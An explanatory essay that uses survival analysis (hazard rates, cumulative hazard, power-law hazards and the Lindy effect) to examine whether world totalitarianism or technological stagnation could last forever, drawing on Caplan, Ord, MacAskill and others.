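# Hazard Rates and the Permanence of Totalitarianism and Stagnation

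## Why would a constant yearly chance of exit rule out permanence?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, such as machines, firms or marriages. Its methods also apply to political regimes and economic eras, so they can help assess two fears about humanity's long-term future. One is that a totalitarian government might take control of much or all of the world and never lose it. The other is that technological progress and economic growth might stop and never restart. Writers on both subjects describe these outcomes as "permanent", "perpetual" or "locked in". A sceptical reply is that a condition with the same chance of ending every year will end sooner or later, however small that chance, so nothing can be permanent unless its yearly chance of ending shrinks towards zero.

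### Where the two scenarios come from

The best-known image of endless tyranny comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). An entry on dystopias on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, quotes the line: "imagine a boot stamping on a human face— for ever". Orwell was more hopeful in an essay on the American political writer James Burnham, which a reader quotes in a discussion on the economics website Econlib. He predicted that Burnham's everlasting slave empire would either never arise or not last, "because slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society".

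In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005) while writing the chapter, Caplan starts from how briefly the main totalitarian regimes lasted. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich fell in under thirteen years, and the Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991. He asks whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental". If it was inherent, he grants, totalitarianism probably does not belong among global catastrophic risks. If it was luck, later rulers might learn how to prolong their rule indefinitely.

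In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the same worry into a wider scheme. For Ord, one way humanity could lose its potential without dying out is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but cannot escape a terrible form. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours then took up the political version as a possible cause for its readers to work on. The current edition of its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk over roughly the next century at 0.3%, the product of three guesses: 25% that technology makes entrenchment possible, 25% that someone tries it, and 5% that the attempt succeeds.

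Less has been written about permanent stagnation. The main source is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which gives a 35% chance that growth slows into stagnation this century for reasons other than a global catastrophe. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland thinks 5% is closer to right, mostly because advanced AI seems likely to arrive first. MacAskill writes that stagnation might last "for centuries or even millennia" and suggests an expected length of over a thousand years, while Lifland suggests 600.

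Writers differ on how long "permanent" is. Caplan's threshold is a thousand years. 80,000 Hours defines stable totalitarianism as lasting "many millennia, or even in perpetuity", though later on the same page it also counts a regime that lasts for centuries. MacAskill's stagnation is long but finite. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* describes a society whose rulers or ideology stay in place "indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years".

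Ord does not claim that such regimes would be literally permanent. In a passage quoted in an older edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord says that they need not be impossible to break out of, and refers to what follows "when they end (as they eventually must)". One of Ord's examples is a dystopia that lasts until an outside force destroys humanity. Such a dystopia is effectively permanent because it lasts as long as civilisation does, whether or not it would have ended later.

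These differences matter because the sceptical argument is about lasting literally for ever, and applies much less to lasting a thousand years. The older 80,000 Hours profile confuses the two. It reports Caplan's estimate as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", then objects that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. The objection is fair, but Caplan was estimating the risk of totalitarianism that lasts a thousand years or more. The current edition quotes his wording in full.

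### The argument

The sceptical argument concerns *exit*, the event that ends the condition. Exit is the fall of the regime in the case of totalitarianism and the restart of growth in the case of stagnation.

1. A condition is permanent only if exit fails to happen in every future year, without end.
2. In any year that begins with the condition still in place, exit has some chance k of happening, and k is greater than zero.
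3. That chance is the same in every year.
4. So the chance of getting through n years without exit is (1 − k) multiplied by itself n times, and this product falls towards zero as n grows.
5. Therefore the chance that the condition lasts for ever is zero, and its expected duration is a finite number of years, roughly 1/k.

Steps 4 and 5 are arithmetic, and they apply to anything that can last or fail to last. In *Survival Strategies*, the mathematician David Eubanks (2008) does the same calculation for computer files, species and civilisations. If the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 1, the probability of surviving for ever is "exactly zero". That probability can be above zero only if the yearly chance of survival climbs towards 1. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start from the same result and treat it as the obstacle that any plan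 for immortality has to overcome.

Anyone who believes in permanence must therefore reject premise 2 or premise 3. Rejecting premise 2 means saying that exit is impossible from the start, which is hard to believe of any human institution. The historical record doesn't support it either. 80,000 Hours lists foreign enemies, internal resistance and botched successions as the forces that brought down earlier totalitarian regimes, and finds that no such regime has kept an unchanging grip for more than about a century. The serious dispute is therefore over premise 3, which is stronger than a sceptic of permanence needs. Even if the yearly chance varies, the product in step 4 still shrinks to zero as long as that chance never drops below some fixed positive number.

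### Hazard, survival and a café's glasses

The standard vocabulary is easiest to learn from a simple example. Suppose a café buys 1,000 identical glasses, and each year 10% of those still in use break. An old glass is as likely to break as a new one.

A glass exits when it breaks. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that exit happens, given that it has not happened yet. For these glasses, it is 10% a year. The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that the condition still holds at time t. Of 1,000 glasses, 900 remain after one year, 810 after two and 729 after three, so S(1) is 0.9, S(2) is 0.81 and S(3) is 0.729. About 349 are left by year ten, and about one by year 66.

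When 10% of the remaining glasses break each year, the number of breakages falls from 100 to 90 to 81 because fewer glasses are left to break. The hazard rate stays at 10% throughout, so a falling number of exits doesn't show that the survivors have become safer.

The last term is the *cumulative hazard*, which is the hazard rate added up over time. A glass that has spent five years at 10% a year has run up a cumulative hazard of 0.5. This quantity is useful because it fixes the chance of survival all by itself. If H(t) is the cumulative hazard at time t, then

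S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

where e is the constant 2.718… from the mathematics of continuous growth and decay. A regime that runs a 1% hazard for a century and a regime that runs a 0.1% hazard for a millennium have each accumulated a hazard of 1, and each has the same chance of having come through, e^(−1), or about 37%. Sandberg and Armstrong use this fact to deal with risks that vary. They measure time by accumulated risk in place of years, and on that clock any pattern of danger looks constant.

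A condition has some chance of lasting forever if and only if its cumulative hazard levels off at a finite total. A constant hazard above zero adds the same amount every year, so the total grows without limit and the chance of permanence is zero.

### Deriving the formula

Let the hazard rate be a constant k. The condition still holds at time t with probability S(t). Over the next brief moment, of length dt, it ends with probability k × dt if it has lasted that far. So

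S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − k dt).

In other words, the survival function loses height at a speed equal to k times its present height:

dS/dt = −k S(t).

The condition certainly holds at the outset, so S(0) = 1. Only one function starts at 1 and shrinks in this way:

S(t) = e^(−kt).

This is the curve of radioactive decay. It differs slightly from the year-by-year multiplication in step 4 of the argument, because it spreads the risk evenly through the year: a hazard rate of 1% works out at a 0.995% chance of exit within twelve months. For the small rates that matter here the gap is negligible. (For the café it is visible. A 10% yearly chance corresponds to a continuous rate of about 10.5%.)

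The mean duration is the area under the survival curve e^(−kt), because each future year adds to the expected total the probability that the condition still exists then. From zero to infinity, that area is 1/k. The half-life is the time by which the probability of exit reaches one half. Setting e^(−kt) equal to one half gives t = ln(2)/k, or about 0.693/k. The mean is longer than the half-life because a minority of very long runs raises it, and about 63% of cases end before the mean is reached.

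A constant hazard also means that a regime's expected remaining life doesn't depend on its age. If the hazard is 1% a year, its expected remaining life is 100 years on the day it is founded and still 100 years after it has lasted three centuries.

| Hazard rate per year | Mean duration | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 7 years | about 4 in 10^44 | practically nil |
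| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 0.005% | about 4 in 10^44 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 6,930 years | 90% | 37% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 years | 693,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

In every row, the chance of lasting forever is zero. Cutting the hazard tenfold lengthens the mean duration tenfold, but it can increase the chance of reaching a distant date by much more. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% a year raises the chance of lasting a millennium from about one in 22,000 to better than one in three.

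The formula also helps interpret Caplan's 5%. Suppose, generously, that one world totalitarian government is certain to emerge and that it then faces a constant hazard. To have a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years, it must face a hazard of about 0.3% a year, which gives it an average life of about 330 years. If its emergence is less than certain, as Caplan surely thinks, the hazard must be even lower. So the estimate assumes a regime that can fall but is several times as durable as any totalitarian state on record.

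### Hazards from separate causes add

Regimes can end in more than one way. Suppose that a dictatorship faces a 0.5% yearly hazard from failed successions, 0.3% from invasion and 0.2% from revolt. (The figures are made up, to keep the sums easy.) To last until time t it has to escape all three, and if the causes operate independently the chance of doing so is the product of three survival functions:

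e^(−0.005t) × e^(−0.003t) × e^(−0.002t) = e^(−0.01t).

Multiplying the exponentials adds their exponents, so the total hazard is 1% a year and the mean duration is 100 years. Each cause's share of exits equals its share of the total hazard, so 50% of such regimes would end through failed succession, 30% through invasion and 20% through revolt.

If the regime solves its succession problem completely, the hazard drops to 0.5% a year and the mean lifespan rises to 200 years. If it also becomes safe from invasion, perhaps because no foreign states are left, only the 0.2% yearly risk of revolt remains, and the mean rises to 500 years. That is five times the original mean, but the chance of lasting a millennium has risen nearly three thousand times, from 0.005% to about 13.5%. Anyone whose threshold is a thousand years, as Caplan's is, has good reason to worry about a regime that has dealt with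 two of its three main dangers. But the regime is still not permanent, because any constant yearly risk, however small, is enough to bring it down eventually.

Karnofsky's explanation of why no past ruler managed to freeze a society in place can be read as a longer list of the same kind. Rulers age and die, new generations bring different values, governments cannot monitor everything, climate and resources change, many governments want improvement and so don't try to prevent change, and other societies may attack. Karnofsky expects that very advanced technology could reduce nearly all of these hazards, though it is least likely to reduce the threat of outside attack. The total hazard rate would then fall towards the rate from attack alone, and whether it kept falling would depend on whether that rate fell too.

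Hazards from different causes always add up to the total at any given moment, but removing one leaves the rest unchanged only if they do not depend on each other, and in politics they often do. Caplan describes one such link. A totalitarian state wants successors who still believe in the system, and contact with freer and richer countries erodes belief. The state could isolate its future leaders from the outside world, but then it risks falling dangerously behind its rivals. Isolation therefore lowers the succession hazard but raises the hazard of foreign defeat, and the total may hardly change. A single world government would not face this tradeoff, because there would be no rivals to fall behind and no freer, richer countries to weaken its leaders' belief.

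That is why Caplan's estimate depends so heavily on the number of states. 80,000 Hours reports that it drops to 0.1% if the world keeps as many independent countries as it has now, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. These figures cover the chance that a world tyranny arises as well as the chance that it lasts, so a lower hazard of exit cannot explain the whole gap between them.

Hazards also add in the case of stagnation, where this makes escape more likely. MacAskill points out, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that global stagnation ends as soon as one country restarts sustained technological progress. If a hundred societies each had an independent 0.01% chance a year of doing so, the combined hazard would be 1% a year and stagnation would last 100 years on average. If those societies merged into one culture with the same 0.01% chance that each had before, stagnation would last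 10,000 years on average.

### Certain, finite and short

The sceptical argument tends to combine three claims: that exit is certain eventually, that the expected duration is finite, and that the duration is short. A constant hazard above zero implies the first two but not the third.

With a constant yearly chance of exit, a regime's eventual exit is certain in the sense used in probability theory, which is that the chance of exit by time t gets as close to 100% as anyone likes if t is large enough. There is still no date by which every regime must have ended. At a hazard of 1% a year, about one regime in 22,000 is still standing after a millennium. Endless survival is logically possible, like an endless run of heads from a fair coin, but it has probability zero.

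A constant hazard implies both that a condition is certain to end and that its expected duration is finite. If the hazard can fall over time, a condition may be certain to end but have no finite expected duration, because rare, extremely long runs push the average up without limit.

The argument requires only that k, the yearly chance of exit, be above zero, and how long the condition is likely to last depends on how large k is. If k is one in a million, eventual exit is certain and the mean duration is finite, but the condition still has a 99.5% chance of lasting 5,000 years, about the length of recorded history. It has roughly a 74% chance of lasting 300,000 years, about the age of the human species. Concluding that the condition will end reasonably soon, and not just that it cannot last for ever, therefore requires separate evidence about the size of k.

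The value of k also needs care, because the derivation treats it as a known constant. Nobody knows the hazard rate of a world government that has never existed, so a forecast has to average over several possibilities. MacAskill writes, for example, that even someone who thinks stagnation is 90% likely to last only a couple of centuries and 10% likely to last ten thousand years should expect it to last more than a thousand years. The average is about 1,180 years, of which the unlikely case contributes 1,000. If a single constant hazard rate gave the same average, the chance of stagnation lasting ten thousand years would be around 0.02%, some five hundred times smaller than the 10% in the example.

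Doubt about k has the same effect on the chance of permanence. If a regime has a 2% chance of finding a way to make its hazard vanish, and a 98% chance of its hazard staying at 1% a year, then its chance of lasting forever is above zero and depends on that 2% and on how quickly the hazard would fall.

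## How quickly must the chance of exit fall?

A regime has a chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risks of falling add up to a finite total over all future years. If the total is infinite, the regime is certain to fall eventually, even if its yearly risk drops below one in a thousand, then below one in a million, and keeps dropping for ever.

### The exact condition

The proof is easiest year by year. Write h(n) for the chance of exit in year n, given that the condition is still in place when the year begins. The chance of getting through the first n years is then

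S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

The chance of permanence is the value this product approaches as n grows. If no single year makes exit certain, that chance is above zero exactly when the sum h(1) + h(2) + h(3) + … is finite.

Suppose that the sum is infinite. For any h between 0 and 1, the number 1 − h is no larger than e^(−h). Putting e^(−h) in place of each factor therefore gives

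S(n) ≤ e^(−(h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n))).

The sum in the exponent grows without limit, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and S(n) must shrink to zero too.

Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then after some year N, the remaining yearly risks of exit add up to less than one half. The chance of exit after year N cannot exceed that total, so a condition that survives past year N has a better than even chance of lasting forever. It also has some chance of surviving that long, because there are only finitely many years up to N and exit is not certain in any of them. The chance of lasting forever is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

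In continuous time, the condition follows from S(t) = e^(−H(t)). If the cumulative hazard levels off at a total H, the chance of permanence is e^(−H). The yearly and continuous versions agree if a yearly chance h adds −ln(1 − h) to the cumulative hazard, which is the definition in *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age. For small risks this is almost the same as h, so a yearly chance of 1% adds 0.01005.

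This argument does not assume that what happens in one year is independent of what happens in another, because h(n) already describes the prospects of a condition that has survived so far. Steel (2014), in *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, proves a related result, also without assuming independence. If a condition always has at least some fixed chance above zero of eventually ending, however long it has already lasted, then it is certain to end. A regime therefore cannot have a 30% chance of eventually falling at every date in its life. For permanence to be possible, the chance that a surviving regime will ever fall must shrink towards zero.

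Standard survival analysis rules out permanence by definition. It models events that happen exactly once, and *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) notes that this requires the cumulative hazard to grow without limit. Ord (2023) explains in a footnote to *The Lindy Effect* that if cumulative hazard stayed bounded, the object "would have a nonzero chance of lasting forever", which the standard definition of a hazard rate does not allow. Statisticians who need to allow for permanence add a "cure fraction", the share of cases in which the event never happens. Anyone who fits a standard survival model to the history of regimes therefore assumes that every regime ends, so the fitted model cannot be evidence that they all do.

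### A hazard that falls as a power of time

A simple family of hazards shows where the border lies. Let the hazard rate at time t be

c / t^a,

counting from year 1. The constant c sets the hazard in year 1, and the exponent a sets how steeply it falls. If a is 1, the hazard halves whenever the regime's age doubles. If a is 2, the hazard drops to a quarter.

Adding up the hazard from year 1 to year t gives, for any a other than 1,

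H(t) = c × (t^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a).

When a is below 1, the power of t in this formula is positive, so H(t) grows without limit and exit is certain. H(t) also grows fast enough to keep the mean duration finite. With c = 0.5 and a = 0.5, for example, H(t) is √t − 1, and a regime that has reached year 1 lasts four more years on average.

When a is exactly 1, the sum is a logarithm: H(t) = c × ln(t). The survival function is then

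S(t) = t^(−c).

The chance of lasting to year t, t^(−c), falls to zero as t grows, so eventual exit is certain here too. But if c is 1 or less, the mean duration is infinite because the area under t^(−c) is infinite. If c is above 1, the mean remaining duration at year 1 is 1/(c − 1) years, which is one year for c = 2 and ten years for c = 1.1.

When a is above 1, the power of t is negative and dies away, so the cumulative hazard levels off at c/(a − 1). The chance of never exiting is

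e^(−c/(a−1)).

The table sets c at 0.5 throughout, so that every regime faces the same hazard in year 1.

| Exponent a | Chance of reaching year 100 | Chance of reaching year 10,000 | Chance of reaching year 1,000,000 | Chance of never exiting | Mean remaining duration at year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | practically nil | practically nil | 0 | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.05% | about 1 in 3 million | 0 | 53 years |
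| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 16% | 5% | 2.4% | 0.7% | infinite |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | infinite |

If a = 1, about 1,000 of a million regimes are still standing after a million years, and all of them will eventually fall. If a = 2, nearly all the losses come in the first few decades. About 607,000 regimes are still standing after a million years, and on average fewer than one of them will ever fall.

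The reason is clearer if age is measured in doublings. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the regime has a 29% chance of falling between years 1 and 2. If it survives, it faces the same chance between years 2 and 4, and, if it lasts that long, between years 1,000 and 2,000. Every doubling adds the same amount of hazard, so the total grows without limit. With a = 2 and the same c, each doubling adds half as much hazard as the one before (0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625), so the total never exceeds 0.5.

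The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 show that hazards near the border may be hard to tell apart. At year 100 they are about 0.8% and 0.3% a year, a difference that a historian with a few dozen cases could easily miss. Yet the first gives a mean duration of about half a century, while the second gives a small chance of lasting for ever.

### Why a chance that tends to zero is not enough

Permanence requires the yearly chance of exit to tend to zero, because even a tiny constant chance, repeated forever, adds up to an infinite total.

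The converse fails. Suppose that the chance of exit is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. Steel uses almost the same sequence as an example of an accident that must, still in the technical sense, eventually happen even though its yearly probability keeps falling. In ordinary probability theory, the chance of surviving all of these hazards is zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead assigns an infinitesimal chance, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

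A model of evolution produces this kind of hazard without anyone specifying it directly. *Models for species evolution with random deaths* (Braunsteins and Rolfe, 2026) starts from an existing model in which, at each step, either a new species appears with a random fitness between 0 and 1 or the least fit species dies. If births outnumber deaths, a species that is fit enough has some chance of surviving for ever. If 60% of steps are births, a species of fitness 0.9 has a 95% chance of this when there are nine less fit species.

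Braunsteins and Rolfe then change the rule so that some deaths strike a species picked at random from all those alive. As the number of species grows, each one's chance of dying at random falls towards zero. But the number alive rises by at most one per step, so after n steps there are at most n species, and each one's chance of a random death is at least some constant divided by n. This is the a = 1 case, where the risk falls too slowly to allow permanent survival. They prove that every species eventually dies out, however fit it is.

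Long spells of calm do not make a regime permanent either. A regime might run no risk in ordinary years but face occasional crises, such as a disputed succession or a famine, each with a 1% chance of bringing it down. Such a regime has a 37% chance of surviving 100 crises and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. If the crises never stop coming, its chance of lasting forever is zero, however many quiet years separate them.

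This holds even if the crises become extremely rare. Let them come in years 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Only six strike in the first million years, and the regime has a 94% chance of surviving all six. Its average risk over that period is about 6 in 100 million a year, and the average keeps falling. Exit is certain all the same, because the risk in the crisis years themselves stays at 1%. (The expected duration is infinite. The wait for the next crisis grows tenfold each time, while the chance of still being there to meet it falls by only 1%.)

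The regime could have some chance of lasting forever if the crises eventually stop, or if each is less likely than the last to end the regime and these probabilities fall fast enough to have a finite sum. Probabilities of 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on fall too slowly. A dictatorship with mortal rulers cannot avoid successions, so it would have to keep making them safer.

Steel's paper builds on a theorem by the mathematician Peter Jagers that extends this reasoning to populations. Suppose that, for any given size, a population of that size or smaller always has at least some fixed chance above zero of eventually dying out. This chance may differ between sizes and be arbitrarily small for large ones. Then the population will either die out or grow without limit. If the same assumption holds for a regime's strength, however it is measured, then a regime that keeps sinking back to some former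 level of weakness will eventually fall.

### Declines that are fast enough

Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if their infinite product is above zero. His main example starts from a chance p of surviving the first year and raises it to an ever smaller power, so that the chance of surviving year t is

p^(b^(t−1)),

with b below 1. If p is 90% and b is 0.6, the chance of exit is 10% in the first year, 6.1% in the second and 3.7% in the third. Multiplying all the survival chances together adds up the powers, 1 + b + b² + …, and this sum is 1/(1 − b).

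Eubanks calls the sum the "years at risk". It is the number of years at the first year's level of risk that would be as dangerous as the endless future. For b = 0.6 it is 2.5, so surviving for ever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at the initial risk. With p at 90%, the chance of either is 77%.

He also considers sequences in which the yearly hazard falls much more slowly, as c/n^(1+ε) for some small positive ε. These are the yearly counterpart of an exponent a just above 1. They are all survivable, but the years at risk are at least 1/ε. There are about 1.64 years at risk when ε = 1, and at least 100 when ε = 0.01. In the second case, a regime with a 10% risk in its first year would have at most a 0.003% chance of lasting for ever. So a hazard that only just falls fast enough gives a regime little chance of lasting for ever unless its first-year risk is very low.

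A steady percentage decline is easier to picture. Take a hazard that starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 1% of its current value each year. The total is

0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01 × 100 = 1,

so the chance of never exiting is e^(−1), or about 37%. That equals the chance of surviving a single century at a constant 1%. By the thousandth year the hazard is down to about one in 2.3 million.

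For any steady percentage decline, the cumulative hazard is the starting hazard divided by the yearly rate of decline. A regime that starts with a 1% yearly risk of ending and cuts that risk by 5% a year has a cumulative hazard of 0.2 and an 82% chance of permanence. If it cuts the risk by only 0.1% a year, the total is 10 and the chance is about 0.005%. Both regimes satisfy the mathematical condition, but a regime has much chance of permanence only if the yearly percentage decline in its risk is at least about as large as the starting risk.

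Ord applies the same arithmetic to humanity's survival in a passage from *The Precipice*, reproduced in the EA Forum post *what is existential security*. If the risk of existential catastrophe started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering one would be about 90.46%. Ord compares the finite total of these risks to a budget that humanity must spread over its entire future. Similarly, a tyranny could last forever only if its risks of ending, added up over all future centuries, had a finite total.

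According to the post, totalitarianism or stagnation can be effectively permanent even if the chance of exit never falls, as long as that chance is small enough for the time available. For example, if the chance of exit stays at one in 100 trillion a year and a final physical limit is a trillion years away, the total chance of exit is only about 1%.

The calculations so far assume a single smooth decline, but a hazard may result from opposing trends. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which is about the survival of civilisation, gives an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures make it less so. Dangers grow as (1 + t)^k, and safety measures divide the risk by (1 + t)², so the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and civilisation has a 13.5% chance of surviving for ever. If k is 0.9, the cumulative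 hazard is 10, and the chance is about 0.005%. If k is at least 1 but less than 2, the chance is zero, even though the hazard still tends to zero. Similarly, a regime whose methods of control improve steadily could lose its chance of lasting for ever if the threats to it grew a little faster.

Separate causes of exit make the condition harder to meet, because their hazards add, and the sum over all time is finite only if each cause's own sum is finite. A regime whose risk of invasion falls as 1/t² and whose risk of revolt falls as 1/t is therefore certain to end. Almost all of the remaining risk eventually comes from revolt, and the regime would still be certain to end if invasion were impossible.

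### Three classes of duration

Whether exit is certain and whether the expected duration is finite are separate questions, so durations fall into three classes.

In the **finite mean** class, exit is certain and the expected duration is finite. This class includes any hazard that stays above a fixed positive floor, such as a constant one, as well as hazards that fall as c/t^a with a below 1 or as c/t with c above 1. A regime's hazard can fall every year toward zero and its expected life can still be quite short, as in the example with a = 0.9, where the mean is 53 years.

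**Exit can be certain even when the mean lifetime is infinite.** This happens with a hazard of c/t when c is at or below 1, and with the regime whose crises come in years 10, 100 and 1,000. A typical regime can still be short-lived. With c = 0.5, half of the regimes that reach year 1 have fallen by year 4, but the few long survivors raise the average without limit as the count is extended. Counting only the time between year 1 and year 100, regimes last 18 years on average. The average is 198 years if the count runs to year 10,000, and 1,998 years if it runs to year 1,000,000.

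Ord describes a plausible mechanism for this pattern, suggested by the writer Nassim Taleb (2021). In it, a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random, with no overall trend, and its life ends when robustness hits a minimum. In the long run, the chance of survival then falls in proportion to t^(−0.5), as it does for c = 0.5. Ord also shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce a similar tail.

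Ord thinks a model can have an infinite mean without being physically absurd, since a mean only summarises a distribution. But he warns that such a mean depends entirely on durations far longer than any on record, which some unmodelled event could cut short. In the example with c = 0.5, if civilisation were certain to end by year 1,000,000, the mean would fall from infinity to under 2,000 years, while the median would stay at four years.

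**True permanence** is possible when the cumulative hazard is finite, because there is then a chance above zero that exit never happens. The expected duration is infinite in this case, but it can also be infinite when exit is certain, so an infinite expected duration does not by itself show that permanence is possible.

In this class, the histories of things that have ended can be misleading. With the earlier hazard that starts at 1% and shrinks by 1% a year, about 63% of regimes eventually fall, and half of those falls happen within 48 years. Someone who studied only the fallen regimes would conclude that this type of government is short-lived, though more than a third never end. Ecologists face the same problem. In the animal population model in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025), extinction is certain if the growth rate is zero or negative, but a population with a positive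 growth rate may persist indefinitely. The paper warns that extinction times calculated by assuming extinction will happen can greatly overstate the risk, and it recommends using the unconditional probability of extinction by a given date.

A small change in circumstances can move something through all three classes. Braunsteins and Rolfe study the evolutionary model in which only the least fit species dies. They consider the group of species below a chosen level of fitness and ask how long the group takes to disappear again after each disappearance. When 60% of steps are births, the critical level is two thirds. The average wait is 4 steps for species below 0.5 and 100 steps for species below 0.66. At exactly two thirds, the group is still certain to disappear again, but the average wait is infinite. At any level above two thirds, births add members to the group faster than deaths remove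 them, and after some point the group never disappears again.

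## Does long survival show that exit is becoming less likely?

We can't observe a regime's hazard rate directly, but we can look up the regime's age and might try to infer the rate from it. A dictatorship that has lasted three generations seems harder to remove than one founded last year. If the hazard rate does decline with age, long survival might be evidence of the kind of decline that permanence requires.

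Writers on the subject call this pattern the Lindy effect. In some classes of things, but not others, the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. This can happen even when nothing in the class ever becomes safer, so a long record is much weaker evidence of a falling hazard than it looks.

### From comedians to power laws

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss their work. In a 1964 magazine article, the critic Albert Goldman described their theory that the more exposure a television comedian had already had, the less of his career remained. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in 1982 for nearly the opposite idea, that a person's past output will on average "continue for an equal additional amount". Taleb extended this in *Antifragile* (2012) to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan.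 A book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten more years, for another fifty after that.

Taleb argues that the Lindy effect applies only to things that are not perishable, and that it arises because they grow more robust under stress. Ord doubts both claims. Many insects, frogs and grasses are as perishable as people, but so many of their young die that the survivors have a longer remaining life expectancy than newborns. In these species the effect lasts for much of the lifespan, until ageing raises the death rate.

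Ord also distinguishes the broad Lindy effect, in which expected remaining life rises with age, from the narrow Lindy effect, in which it equals age or some fixed multiple of age.

A hazard that keeps falling always gives the broad effect, but the gain may be small relative to the regime's age. In the earlier example, where the hazard is 0.5 divided by the square root of the regime's age, the regime has on average four years left at age 1, 22 years at age 100 and 202 years at age 10,000. The last figure is only about 2% of the regime's age.

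Taleb's own formal version of the effect also misses this case. In *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021), he takes the expected total lifespan of things that have reached age K and divides it by K. He classes the lifetimes as Lindy if this ratio settles above 1 as K grows, and says that life expectancy falls with age if it settles at 1. This test identifies the narrow effect but misses milder cases of the broad one, such as the regime just described, for which the ratio settles at 1 although life expectancy rises for ever.

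The narrow effect fixes the shape of the survival function completely, as Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, worked out. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signs of technology on other worlds, follows his derivation. Suppose that mean remaining life is always p times the present age t. Mean remaining life is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by the height of the curve at t, so

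∫ S(u) du (from t to infinity) = p × t × S(t).

Differentiating both sides gives −S(t) = p S(t) + p t S′(t). The hazard rate is −S′(t)/S(t), and rearranging shows that it equals

(1 + 1/p) / t.

This is the c/t hazard from the border case between certain exit and possible permanence, with c = 1 + 1/p. The survival function falls as t^(−c), so survival times follow a Pareto distribution.

We can also find c from the median remaining life, the time it takes for half of the current survivors to exit. If it is always q times the current age, then S((1 + q)t) is half of S(t), so c = ln(2)/ln(1 + q).

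The two versions of "as long again as it has lasted so far" therefore require different values of c. If the mean remaining life equals age, c is 2, whereas if the median does, c is 1 and the mean is infinite. As Ord points out, both cannot hold at once, so anyone who applies the narrow effect to a regime has to choose. The choice greatly changes the probability of very long survival. With c = 1, one in ten regimes that reach age 100 also reach age 1,000, compared with one in a hundred with c = 2.

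### A falling estimate for an unchanging regime

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a Lindy effect two centuries ago in a setting where nothing changes at all. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and the first n draws are all white. If every proportion of black balls was equally credible at the outset, the chance that the next ball is black is

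1/(n + 2).

After eight white balls, the chance that the next ball is black is 10%, and after 98 it is 1%. The urn's contents haven't changed, but the person drawing has learned from the long run of white balls that black ones are probably rare.

Ord carries this over to continuous time. Suppose that a regime has a constant hazard rate k, but nobody knows what it is, and every value between 0 and some maximum K is equally credible. For any given k the survival function is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the possible values gives

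S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

Once Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible, and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). The hazard rate that goes with this averaged curve, which Ord calls the effective hazard, is

1/t − K/(e^(Kt) − 1).

The effective hazard starts at K/2 and soon comes very close to 1/t. If K is 10% a year, for example, the effective hazard is 5% at the start, 4.2% after ten years, 1.9% after fifty, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. At late ages this is the median form of the narrow Lindy effect. But the regime's actual risk is, by assumption, constant throughout.

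The estimate falls because survival is evidence about k. A regime with a hazard of 10% a year has about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a century, while one with a hazard of 0.1% has a 90% chance. After a century of survival, an observer should therefore give much less weight to high values of k and more to low ones. Ord points out that this is a change in the observer's estimate and that the regime itself hasn't changed.

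An observer's estimate of the hazard can fall even while the regime is getting weaker. Ord lets the hazard grow as a power of age, with an unknown scale, and still finds a Lindy effect. Suppose that a regime's hazard is k times its age, and that k is equally likely to be anything up to 0.1 percentage points per year. The effective hazard climbs to about 2.2% at age 70, then falls to 1% at age 200 and 0.5% at age 400, because the growing evidence that k is low outweighs the decay. Yet for any k above zero, the regime's actual hazard rises every year.

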